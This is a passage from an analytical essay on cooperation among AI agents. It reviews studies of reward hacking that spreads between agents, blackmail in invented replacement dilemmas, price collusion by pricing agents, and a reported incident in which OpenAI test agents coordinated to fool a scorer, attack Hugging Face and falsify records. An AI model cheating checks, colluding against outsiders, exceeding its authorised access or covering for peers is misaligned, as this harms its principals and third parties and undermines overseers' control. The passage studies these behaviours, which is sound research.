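| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers also made GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps. With fifteen steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o drew up the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though nothing in the prompt referred to self-interest.

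Over ten rounds, average earnings were 3,932 points in groups of four GPT-4o agents and 740 in groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by letting them contribute. GPT-4o's cooperation then declined, and o1's rose somewhat.

In the second experiment, from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompts contained the rules and the history of play, but no goal or hint of what players ought to do. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people in an earlier version of the game. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and joined the group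 with sanctions only 28% of the time.

These generous models may have contributed for reasons other than care. In one printed sample, Llama's stated reason for contributing everything was that this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the group, so with all seven players in one group, a player who contributed 20 tokens got back only about 4.6 of them. Llama also cited the hope of rewards from the other players, which might have made up some of the loss. If part of its generosity came from a mistake about the payoffs, better reasoning would remove that part. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that increasingly cooperative models appealed to the common good far more often than increasingly selfish ones did.

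All these models are old now, and later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In *CoopEval*, newer models told to maximise their points defected whether or not they reasoned step by step. Fable also reasons before it answers, and it was the most generous of the three models in Perrault and Wilder's tests. More likely, reasoning makes a model act more consistently on whatever aim it infers it has. When the prompt left the aim open, o1 usually pursued its own points and Claude 3.7 usually did not. The museum's agent will have all night to reason, so if this explanation is right, a designer cannot rely on generosity that a model shows only when it answers quickly.

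### Cheating that spreads

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently once it sees what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, as the museum's agent would if it padded out a poor picture search to satisfy the inspector. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and allowed them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program return the faulty test's wrong answer.

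Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions about the system accepting code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

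When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted to a single accepted cheat in the record too. GPT-4.1 then cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time.

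An accepted cheat may spread because other agents take its acceptance as permission, or because they learn from its code how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

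This is a difficulty for the view that mechanisms are enough. The earlier arithmetic on inspections holds only if a missed cheat doesn't change how other agents behave. In these teams, a faulty check did change how the next agents behaved, and even a good reviewer could not fully undo the effect of seeing the cheat. Honest agents could limit the effect if they spoke early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% cheated despite the same warning if it was already marked as accepted.

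Cheating also spread between agents that saw only a few others. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On the other problem used in the networks, no agent copied the planted cheat.

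Agents can thus come to share a disposition that harms the people they work for. Whether "disposition" is the right word depends on how long the tendency lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the tendency therefore disappeared with the conversation. That is reassuring if an operator can restart a corrupted agent, but less so for agents that keep a long memory to build trust with their partners.

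### How far trained character carries over

Developers try to give models a more durable character through training, but they can train on only a few kinds of situation, and agents will meet many others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using invented dilemmas in which an AI system could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It mainly studies two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

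Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples much like the test, in all of which the AI system behaved well, reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas and took no autonomous action, worked at least as well. Training on these conversations also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit by more than training on examples that resembled the test did.

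A developer could make the same mistake with cooperation by training a model on thousands of prisoner's dilemmas and then offering its excellent score on those games as proof of good character. The moral fine-tuning of Gemma 2 raised a similar doubt.

Explaining the intended character also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training in good behaviour can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended character. Training on examples of kept promises may therefore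 not determine whether a model learns to honour agreements, to please whoever is watching or to follow local custom.

These results suggest that training a model to explain its principles, which brings it closer to Weber's value-rational actor, has a practical advantage over training it only to act well. But none of the experiments tested cooperation between agents, so the conclusion may not extend to bargains and promises.

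There were also signs that the character was tied to the name Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt called the AI system something else. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. This matters in commerce because companies like to give an agent their own name and personality, so the museum may choose a model for its character and then weaken that character by renaming it.

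Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that character training has not in practice overcome the effects of badly designed rewards, especially for work that is hard to check, and that models often seem to barely try on such tasks. A picture search that nobody can properly assess is this kind of work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

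### What a test of stability would need

The best evidence of steady good behaviour comes from three models. Claude Fable 5.1 gave weight to other agents' interests in an invented economy where it had no principal and no audience. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy accepted cheats in programming tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its promises in the contract experiments of Wyse and colleagues, usually while it still needed its partner's help. A result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same company. In a different experiment, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

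It would be better to test one model in all these situations and state beforehand which changes should affect what it does. If the museum's agent cares about the publisher, it should behave the same under a new name, in another language or without an audience, and it should help less when its help does less good. With an *α* of 0.6, it should give up 1 unit to bring the publisher 2, but not to bring it only 1.2. An agent that helps merely out of habit would help in both cases. To detect a sense of obligation, testers could compare deals where the agent had given its word with otherwise identical deals where it had not. They could then raise the temptation step by step until the agent broke its promise, which would give an estimate of how much it would give up to keep its word.

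The instructions should be the kind real principals write, such as "get us the best price you can". Perrault and Wilder's models became much less generous after one paragraph about rewards, and a museum might write such a paragraph without intending harm. Some trials should also come late in long conversations, after the agent has watched others cheat and prosper. The deals should look real, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. Reading the agent's reasoning will not solve this problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

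Finally, a test needs many more trials than most experiments have run. Opus 5.5 did not cheat in 84 trials, but a model that cheats 3.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 84 independent trials without cheating (0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05). Such a model would cheat about 35 times in a thousand deals. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 trials without cheating, and they would have to repeat them whenever the developer changed the model. Even then, they would know only how the museum's agent treats the publisher's agent. Two agents that reliably cooperate with each other might also do so when it harms the museum or someone outside the deal.

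## What cooperation among agents means for people outside the group

Suppose the museum and a nearby library both license old photographs, and each has an agent that sets its fees. If the two agents stop undercutting each other, both institutions earn more and the schools that buy the pictures pay more. From the museum's and the library's point of view, their agents have cooperated. The contracts, promises and sympathies that make agents dependable partners in a catalogue deal could also help them keep fees high. A designer therefore has to ask which basis of cooperation is safest for people who have no part in it.

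### Open and closed relationships

In *Open and Closed Relationships*, Weber called a relationship open if its rules let anyone take part who wants to and is able to, and closed to the extent that its rules exclude certain people, limit their part or attach conditions to it. Both of his types of relationship, communal and associative, can be closed. Families are usually closed by tradition, lovers out of feeling, religious groups because of shared beliefs, and monopolistic business associations out of expediency. Members have an interest in openness if they expect newcomers to improve their position, and in closure if they expect to gain more from a monopoly. Weber's guilds recruited when they needed numbers and restricted entry when they wanted to protect their trade.

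Some arrangements that protect honest agents are closed in this sense. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself shuts out every other honest program. A waiting period for new names resembles the probation that Weber listed among possible conditions of entry. He noted that groups often close themselves to maintain quality, but usually have an economic motive as well. A rule that keeps cheats out of a market may also protect established agents from competition.

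Weber also warned that having something in common does not by itself make people a community. A shared language makes it easier for people to deal with one another, but it can give them a feeling of community only once they become aware of others who speak a different one. By the same reasoning, identical weights alone do not make two agents a community. The agents might come to feel or act like one after meeting agents or people unlike themselves, but they would then also see those others as outsiders.

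The members of a cartel don't need to feel that they belong together, and they may even dislike one another. Weber observed that people who trade in a market form no further association unless some of them make agreements to improve their competitive position, or all of them agree on rules for the market. A cartel is an agreement of the first kind, so in Weber's terms it is associative. Some of the sellers make it among themselves, and the buyers have no say in it.

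### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Sellers may not even need an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next decision. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but did not suggest collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

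The firms sold similar products that cost 1 to supply. By the experiment's demand formula, two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single period charge about 1.47 and earn 22 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 on each product. If only one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.47, it earns 37 and the other earns 12. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means keeping the price high. When both do so, they gain 23 together, but their customers lose 39, measured by what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

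Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices exceeded the competitive level under both. Firms earned close to monopoly profits under the prompt that merely repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Prices and profits were lower under the other prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The main result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

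The agents kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. On average, an agent lowered its price after its competitor did and kept it lower for several periods. To test whether fear of a price war affected the agents' choices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices that were higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. Repetition thus sustains high prices the same way it sustains honest work in a series of catalogue deals.

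Later experiments found similar behaviour, but not in every case. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave weight to future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price when they used DeepSeek-R1, and 57% more when they used a recent closed model. Short-sighted agents charged much less. Agents may also divide a market between them instead of raising prices within it, as agents selling several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

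*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a market in which high prices should be harder to sustain, because the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. Agents that set a price each period and saw a full record of their competitor's prices still kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive level. The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues'. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history. The size of these effects is uncertain, because each version ran only five times and the results varied widely.

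### Caring about a competitor

Agents that care about each other can keep prices higher without the threat of retaliation. The table applies the weight *α* from the catalogue deal to a single period in Fish and colleagues' market. If each agent adds *α* times the other firm's profit to its own, the firms charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − (1 + *α*)*q*), where *q* is the share of potential customers that buys from each firm. A higher *α* raises this price.

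| What each agent counts | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own firm's profit | 1.47 | 22 | 72 |
| Also the other firm's profit, with *α* = 0.6 | 1.76 | 32 | 46 |
| Also the other firm's profit, with *α* = 1 | 1.92 | 34 | 33 |
| Both firms' profits and the customers' benefit, all in full | 1.00 | 0 | 118 |

An *α* of 0.6 is enough to make both agents work honestly in the catalogue deal. Here, the same *α* raises the price nearly two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, even if the firms will never meet again. In a one-off market, sellers who care about each other but not about their customers therefore harm customers more than selfish sellers do.

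A sense of duty among agents can also harm people outside the group. A selfish seller that has agreed to charge 1.92 may still break the agreement to win customers, which benefits buyers, but a seller that feels bound by its word keeps the agreement. Durkheim noted that a judge would refuse to enforce an agreement with an illegal purpose, but sellers that feel bound to keep even such agreements would make a cartel more stable.

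### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of the evaluation group METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and described it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

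OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit known flaws in software. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they began working together to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

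Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that would produce information the others could use. Coordinators recruited agents near the end of their computing budgets and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. One agent tried to postpone its experiment, then reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too great.

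METR noticed no free riding and found very few explicit trades. The agents shared discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes before their runs ended. These habits would help any group maintain a common good, which selfish agents find difficult. In this case, they helped the agents cheat on OpenAI's test and break into another company's systems.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another persuaded a colleague not to send a deceptive email, but such restraint was rare. Over 90% of the agents already active in the group joined the attack. One reasoned that its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Some raised their concerns with other agents instead.

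### What the sacrifices leave unexplained

These agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake. METR found concern for "peers" and the "collective" in their reasoning, and many were excited to discover one another, which would fit a communal relationship. There was less sign that they saw people as opponents. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from humans, so they may have disregarded outsiders without being hostile to them.

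The agents' stated motives for joining the attack were mostly practical. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The figures do not cover the earlier sacrifices.

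These dramatic sacrifices may be weak evidence of care, because the agents may have had little to lose. Several believed that they had already seen information that would disqualify them. Suppose such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.01 expected passes so that the others can gain 3. An *α* above about 0.003 is enough to justify this, whereas honest work in the catalogue deal requires an *α* above 0.5.

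Another possibility is that the agents treated messages from coordinators as instructions to obey. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had received training in collaboration for certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how that training might have produced this behaviour.

Perrault and Wilder add that the success of similar agents may also have served the agents' own goals. Being near-copies may also have made it easier for them to predict one another and coordinate. Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by giving an agent's copy a reward opposed to the agent's own. An agent that values its group for its own sake should still help the copy, while one that helps only because they share a goal should stop.

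Nobody has run this test on the main model in the incident. OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access afterwards, and METR could not query it. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the very long transcripts, and warned that it often adopted the agents' viewpoint. Their evidence shows that the agents cooperated extensively in ways that harmed outsiders, but it remains uncertain why agents made the sacrifices they did.

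### Loyalty to partners and duty to principals

Whatever the motive, the agents gave one another help that OpenAI had not authorised. Anyone who wants agents to be good partners faces this problem. Suppose the museum's agent notices that the publisher's agent has checked only half of the catalogue. The museum would want to know at once, but its agent has a reason to cover up the mistake if it cares about the other agent or has come to treat the two of them as a team. If the two agents have promised to keep each other's errors confidential, a strict sense of duty also gives it a reason to stay silent.

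An agent that considers only the museum's gain would report the mistake, but it would also join the library in keeping photograph fees high. A disposition that protects principals can therefore fail to protect outsiders.

One remedy is to limit what agents may promise. The museum's agent makes agreements on the museum's behalf, so a designer could train it to treat any promise to deceive the museum as void. It could still keep its word about delivery dates and prices, even when breaking it would be advantageous. Such a limit is easier to set on obligations than on affection, because a designer can state in advance which obligation comes first. An agent with a general attachment to its partner would have to weigh that attachment against the museum's interests each time.

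The limit protects only the museum. If the museum is content for its agent to keep fees high, putting the principal first doesn't protect the schools.

### Care for everyone affected

An agent that also cared about the schools would have a reason to lower the fees. But its principal might object, because if each agent counts everybody's gains in full, both firms sell at cost and make no profit (last row of the table). Two agents that count each other's profits in full must give their customers' benefit about nine-tenths of its full weight just to bring the price back to the competitive level.

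A more practical version would limit the harm an agent may do and let it pursue its principal's interests within those limits. An agent could bargain hard over a photograph and still refuse to break into a computer system. The few refusals in the Hugging Face incident show that current models can recognise such limits, but most of the agents that recognised them went ahead anyway.

Claude Fable 5.1 showed broad generosity in Perrault and Wilder's tests, but only toward other AI models. A model that is generous to every other model may still neglect the people who pay the prices it sets or own the servers it attacks.

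### Contracts open to inspection

Outsiders could also protect themselves by reading what agents agree to. If every contract between the museum's and library's agents were public, a school or a regulator could spot a clause that fixed fees. Associative relationships have an advantage here, because their terms are easier to write down.

But Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without a contract, so there was no clause to find. Reading their prompts would not have been enough either, because the prompts did not mention collusion. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine the prompt, the model, and how a company deploys its agent, including what information the agent receives.

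Agents that can read each other's dispositions cooperate more easily, but competing sellers could also use this ability to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies should not publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat it as communication with competitors. A regulator may therefore need access to a seller's pricing algorithm while denying that access to other sellers.

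An inspector also needs records that the agents cannot alter. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. The examples it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler falsifications.

### Competition law

Where agents keep prices high for profit, the law can try to remove that profit through damages. In Fish and colleagues' market, each firm gains about 11 per period from charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. If an authority catches one case in four, damages must exceed about 46 for each period of high prices to remove the expected gain.

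Bichler and colleagues found that a competitor can also bring down a high price by consistently undercutting it. One simple learning program that could calculate what every possible price would have earned stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging its high price.

An instruction not to collude can lower prices sharply, but a firm has little reason to add one unless the law requires it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient agents given this instruction set prices 29% below the competitive level. In the market described above, a price that low would leave each firm with a profit of about 2 instead of 22.

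Proving a violation is harder. Fish and colleagues cite a warning that collusion could be very difficult to prosecute because companies may not know what strategy their algorithms have learned. A merchant might even ask a model whether it would collude, be told that it wouldn't, and use it in good faith. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has rejected ignorance as an excuse, telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Regulators could hold a company responsible for testing its pricing agent against likely competitors before using it, without having to prove the agent's intent.

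These measures work best when agents cooperate only because it benefits them, since a penalty or a determined competitor changes what is in their interest. They would work less well against the kind of group loyalty that some of OpenAI's agents appeared to show. An operator can threaten to shut down an agent that helps its peers break the rules, but the threat does little to deter an agent already prepared to end its own run for them.

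## Where the comparison with human bonds fails

People developed words such as "loyalty" and "sacrifice" to describe one another, but these words also come to mind when an agent ends its own run to help its peers. In the 1990s, German sociologists began to ask what happens to ideas about human society when engineers build them into software.

### What engineers borrowed from human society

Computer scientists made the comparison first. *Naming the Unnamable* (Malsch, 2000) traces it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when researchers who wanted programs to solve problems together looked to human society for methods. *Socionics* (Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer, 2007) names "contract" and "negotiation" as the first ideas these researchers borrowed. *Sozionik* (Malsch, Florian and colleagues, 1996) turned the practice into a research programme on how technology can learn from society. The programme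 resembles bionics, in which engineers copy nature, as the inventor of Velcro copied burrs. The German research foundation later funded six socionics projects, each run jointly by sociologists and computer scientists.

*Vergesellschaftung und Vergemeinschaftung künstlicher Agenten* (2000), a report from the Technical University of Hamburg-Harburg, takes its title from Weber's terms for association and community. It draws on 25 interviews from 1998 with German researchers who worked on systems of many agents. Their most common method, the "contract net", was associative. One agent advertises a task, others bid for it, and the best bid wins. Machines in a factory could bid for jobs this way, and lorries for deliveries. Researchers also used it to interpret commands. If a user asked a program to move an object on the screen to the left, two agents competed to have their reading accepted, one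 proposing the user's left and the other the left of the scene.

The Hamburg report attributes this preference to the nature of market exchange. Buyers and sellers need to know little about each other, and their behavior follows from a few quantities such as price and time. People had therefore already made exchange rather mechanical before anyone programmed it, while engineers found much less to copy in friendship and family life.

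The borrowed ideas also changed. In one system from 1990, simulated agents had to carry furniture out of a room. An agent whose piece was too heavy looked for another agent in "help mode", and entered help mode itself if it found none. The Hamburg report points out that the programmers could have renamed this "obey mode" without changing anything that happened. The agents could not refuse, so helping was no different from obeying. A team that builds every agent doesn't need the rewards, punishments and convictions that make people cooperate, and the social vocabulary is then little more than a vivid description of the program.

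The vocabulary means more when different people build the agents. A standard language for agents defined "propose" so that an agent making a proposal took on an intention to carry it out under the stated conditions. One researcher interviewed thought such fixed meanings were dangerous, because someone who knew exactly how honest agents understood a message could build an agent to cheat them. Agents that can break a promise, such as the museum's and the publisher's, raise the problems that human institutions deal with, so the comparison with people fits them better than it fitted the furniture movers.

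### A bond that nobody may feel

Weber's definition of a communal relationship requires a subjective feeling of belonging together, and nobody has established whether an AI system feels anything. The Hamburg report left feeling out of its definition because it found no meaningful sense in which software agents had such feelings. It called a relationship communal if its patterns grew out of acquaintance, meaning what each party had learned about the other's behavior from dealing with it directly.

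One researcher in the interviews defined trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will do what it said it would. This definition is easy to apply but covers too much. A bank can make the same estimate about a borrower it would rather not have, and a merchant may know a customer's habits after twenty years without caring about him.

A stricter behavioural reading would require more than acquaintance. Two agents would count as belonging together to the extent that each favoured the other over equally useful strangers, helped it beyond what they had agreed, accepted some disadvantage to do so when nobody was watching, and expected the same in return. Researchers can test all these conditions. The example of the furniture movers suggests another, that the agents must be able to do otherwise.

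Even this reading leaves out some of what feelings do in human bonds. Weber used feelings to explain conduct, and such explanations also help predict what people will do in new situations. Someone who knows that the curator is fond of the editor can guess how she will act if the editor falls ill, moves to a rival or asks her to lie. A list of an agent's past favours supports much weaker guesses. Feelings also affect what people owe the parties, because separating two friends hurts them, while separating two agents that only act like friends may not hurt anyone.

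The first loss weakens the view that agents must care about one another, because its advocates want care to guide agents in situations that designers did not foresee. Shear leaves feelings aside, but that does not avoid the problem. The loss weakens the case for obligation less. Conviction is also partly internal, but a promise specifies what the agent must do, so an observer can check the agent's conduct against it without knowing what the agent feels. The loss does not affect the view that mechanisms are enough, which never relied on feelings.

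### Identical weights do not make a community

Weber warned that shared ancestry or a shared situation, like a shared language, does not by itself create a community. This matters for AI agents because many will be copies of the same model, and a designer might expect copies to stand by one another as relatives do. If outsiders restrict whom a group may marry or mix with, for example, its members do not become a community merely by all reacting in the same way. They become one only if their common feeling about the situation leads them to take account of one another in what they do, and if they also feel that they belong together.

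Suppose the museum's and the publisher's agents run on the same model. They have a common quality, their weights, and a common situation, since their developer has placed both under the same restrictions. They may give almost the same answer when asked about those restrictions. By Weber's standard they still have no relationship, because neither has yet considered the other.

Identical copies do have an advantage over human relatives, because each can treat its own reasoning as evidence of what the other will do. Many of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment did this when they received a high similarity score. But this only helps each copy predict the other, and a selfish agent can use a prediction as well as a loyal one can. Human twins grow up together and may come to care for each other as a result. The museum's copy has instructions to get the best price from the publisher's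 copy, and their common origin gives neither a reason to be lenient with the other.

This difference is a reason to doubt that a sense of belonging will arise by itself among copies. It hardly weakens the view that a readable disposition can serve as a contract, since a program that recognises its own code in another can cooperate without fellow feeling. The difference also offers some reassurance to people outside the group. If shared weights do not create a community, a million copies of a model need not form a faction, although they might still behave alike at the same time for the same reasons.

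### Ties that need a memory

Weber thought that relationships tend to acquire emotional value when the same people keep meeting, but an AI agent can meet the same partner many times without anything accumulating. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) explains that the language model inside an agent keeps nothing from one call to the next and processes only its current input. Whatever makes the agent the same one as yesterday has to come from instructions, stored notes and retrieved documents outside the model.

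Good notes only partly solve the problem, because a fact affects a decision only if it is in the input at that moment. Suppose three facts should guide the museum's agent through the night: it works for the museum, it has promised a careful search, and it has a spending limit. If each fact is in the input at 80% of the steps, independently of the others, all three are there at only about 51% of the steps (0.8³ = 0.512). At the other steps, the agent may cut the search short because its input includes the spending limit but not the promise.

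Perrier and Bennett measure this with two scores. They divide an agent's activity into stretches of several steps. The weak score is the share of stretches in which every fact appears at some point, and the strong score is the share in which all the facts appear together at one step. If the night has ten stretches, and all three facts appear in each but appear together in only four, the agent's weak score is 1.0 and its strong score is 0.4. It would answer correctly if asked about its promise, its employer and its budget one after another. They conclude that an agent can talk like a stable self without being organised like one, and warn that adding a retrieval system can make this worse by retrieving fragments that compete for space.

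People forget promises too, but their dealings with others change them even without notes. The Hamburg report describes how people turn successful conduct into routine and rethink the routine when it fails. The football-playing agents of the time could not do this, because they had a fixed reflex to kick any ball in front of them. A planning program could redirect the kick but not change the reflex. Current models are far more flexible, but an agent whose weights stay fixed after training has a similar limitation. Even a hundred honest deals with the publisher may add to its notes without changing the model.

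This is a serious problem for Shear's idea that wider care grows out of local ties, and it helps explain why he wants systems that keep learning. A history stored in a file is also easier to tamper with than a human friendship, because anyone who can edit the museum agent's notes can add a false record of a long, happy relationship with a partner it has never met.

Repeated dealing for mutual advantage carries over to agents better, because it requires only an accurate record of who cheated. Software may even have an advantage over people, who can keep up only so many acquaintances because each takes time and attention. An agent could consult records on thousands of partners. Obligation can carry over too. A new employee who finds a promise in her predecessor's files keeps it, though she never made it. An agent could treat its notes the same way, provided it reads them before it decides.

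### Dispositions that a developer can change

When an AI developer releases a new version of a model, every agent that uses it may behave differently the next morning. Parents and teachers shape a child's character, but they cannot change it that quickly once the child has grown up.

A disposition that someone else installed may still be the agent's own, since nobody chooses the genes and upbringing from which their own honesty develops. A more practical concern for the publisher is that even good evidence that the museum's agent keeps its word applies only to the model it tested. The developer, which is not a party to the deal, could change the agent's character by replacing that model between the agreement and delivery. The contract can require the museum to keep the same version until the work is done, but the developer could make this impossible by withdrawing the old model.

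Gauthier's constrained maximiser adopts her disposition because it will benefit her, whereas the museum agent's developer chooses the agent's disposition with thousands of customers in mind and may later change it. This weakens the view that readable dispositions can serve as contracts more than it weakens any other, because on that view partners must rely on what they have read.

Installing dispositions through training also has an advantage, because traits that are rare among people could become common among agents within months. A developer that learned to train one reliably honest model could supply any number of honest agents. That would ease the difficulty that constrained agents face while they are few.

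The Hamburg report also compares agents with employees. A person who takes a job already has a general ability to act, and the role restricts only part of it, so she can still cope when something happens that her job description does not mention. An agent built in the 1990s to fill a role could do only what the role specified. Language models are closer to the human employee because they start with broad abilities, which their instructions then narrow.

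Dignum and Dignum (2026) observe in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that earlier designs represented an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments explicitly, so a programmer could look up what the agent had undertaken to do. With a language model, observers have to infer commitments from behaviour, and past behaviour is a poor guide. In their example, an agent books flights that let its user attend a whole conference, but the next time it books a return flight on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale.

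One proposal is to start with an agent of the older kind and have it give particular parts of its work to a language model and check the results. A promise to search the whole archive would then be an entry that a program could compare with what the model had done. This design would make agents more dependable, but partly by moving the obligation from the model's character to a rule.

### Friendship on someone else's behalf

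Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case may be good friends. Their friendship draws on time outside work, and on meals and favours that are theirs to give. An AI agent working for a museum usually has no time outside its work, and almost anything it could give away belongs to the museum.

Even when helping requires no sacrifice, agents can cooperate well with each other and still embarrass the person they are working for. Dignum and Dignum imagine a man who wants to avoid a visitor to his university and has his agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent can look it up. A more eager agent might ask the visitor directly and explain who wants to know and why. Older agent languages had separate kinds of request for these two cases, but agents that use ordinary language have to guess which is meant.

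The communal relationship may therefore be between the agents' principals rather than between the agents. The museum's director and the publisher may have known each other for thirty years, and their agents may only be carrying out what the two friends have arranged. In that case, if the agents treat each other generously, they do so because their principals would. The agents need only understand the friendship well enough to act accordingly.

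The Hamburg report similarly concluded that where sanctions on agents do not reach their users, open systems can work only if people as well as agents are answerable to rules. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer describe three proposals for controlling open markets: build compliance into the agents, have a gatekeeper decide which may enter, or trace each agent to an owner who carries full responsibility. Only the third works without relying on the agents' character or on a check at the entrance, and it places responsibility on the principal rather than the agent.

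Care for other agents is the hardest disposition to reconcile with acting on someone else's behalf. Obligation fits more easily, because people have long known how to keep promises in that role.

### Who is lost when an agent stops

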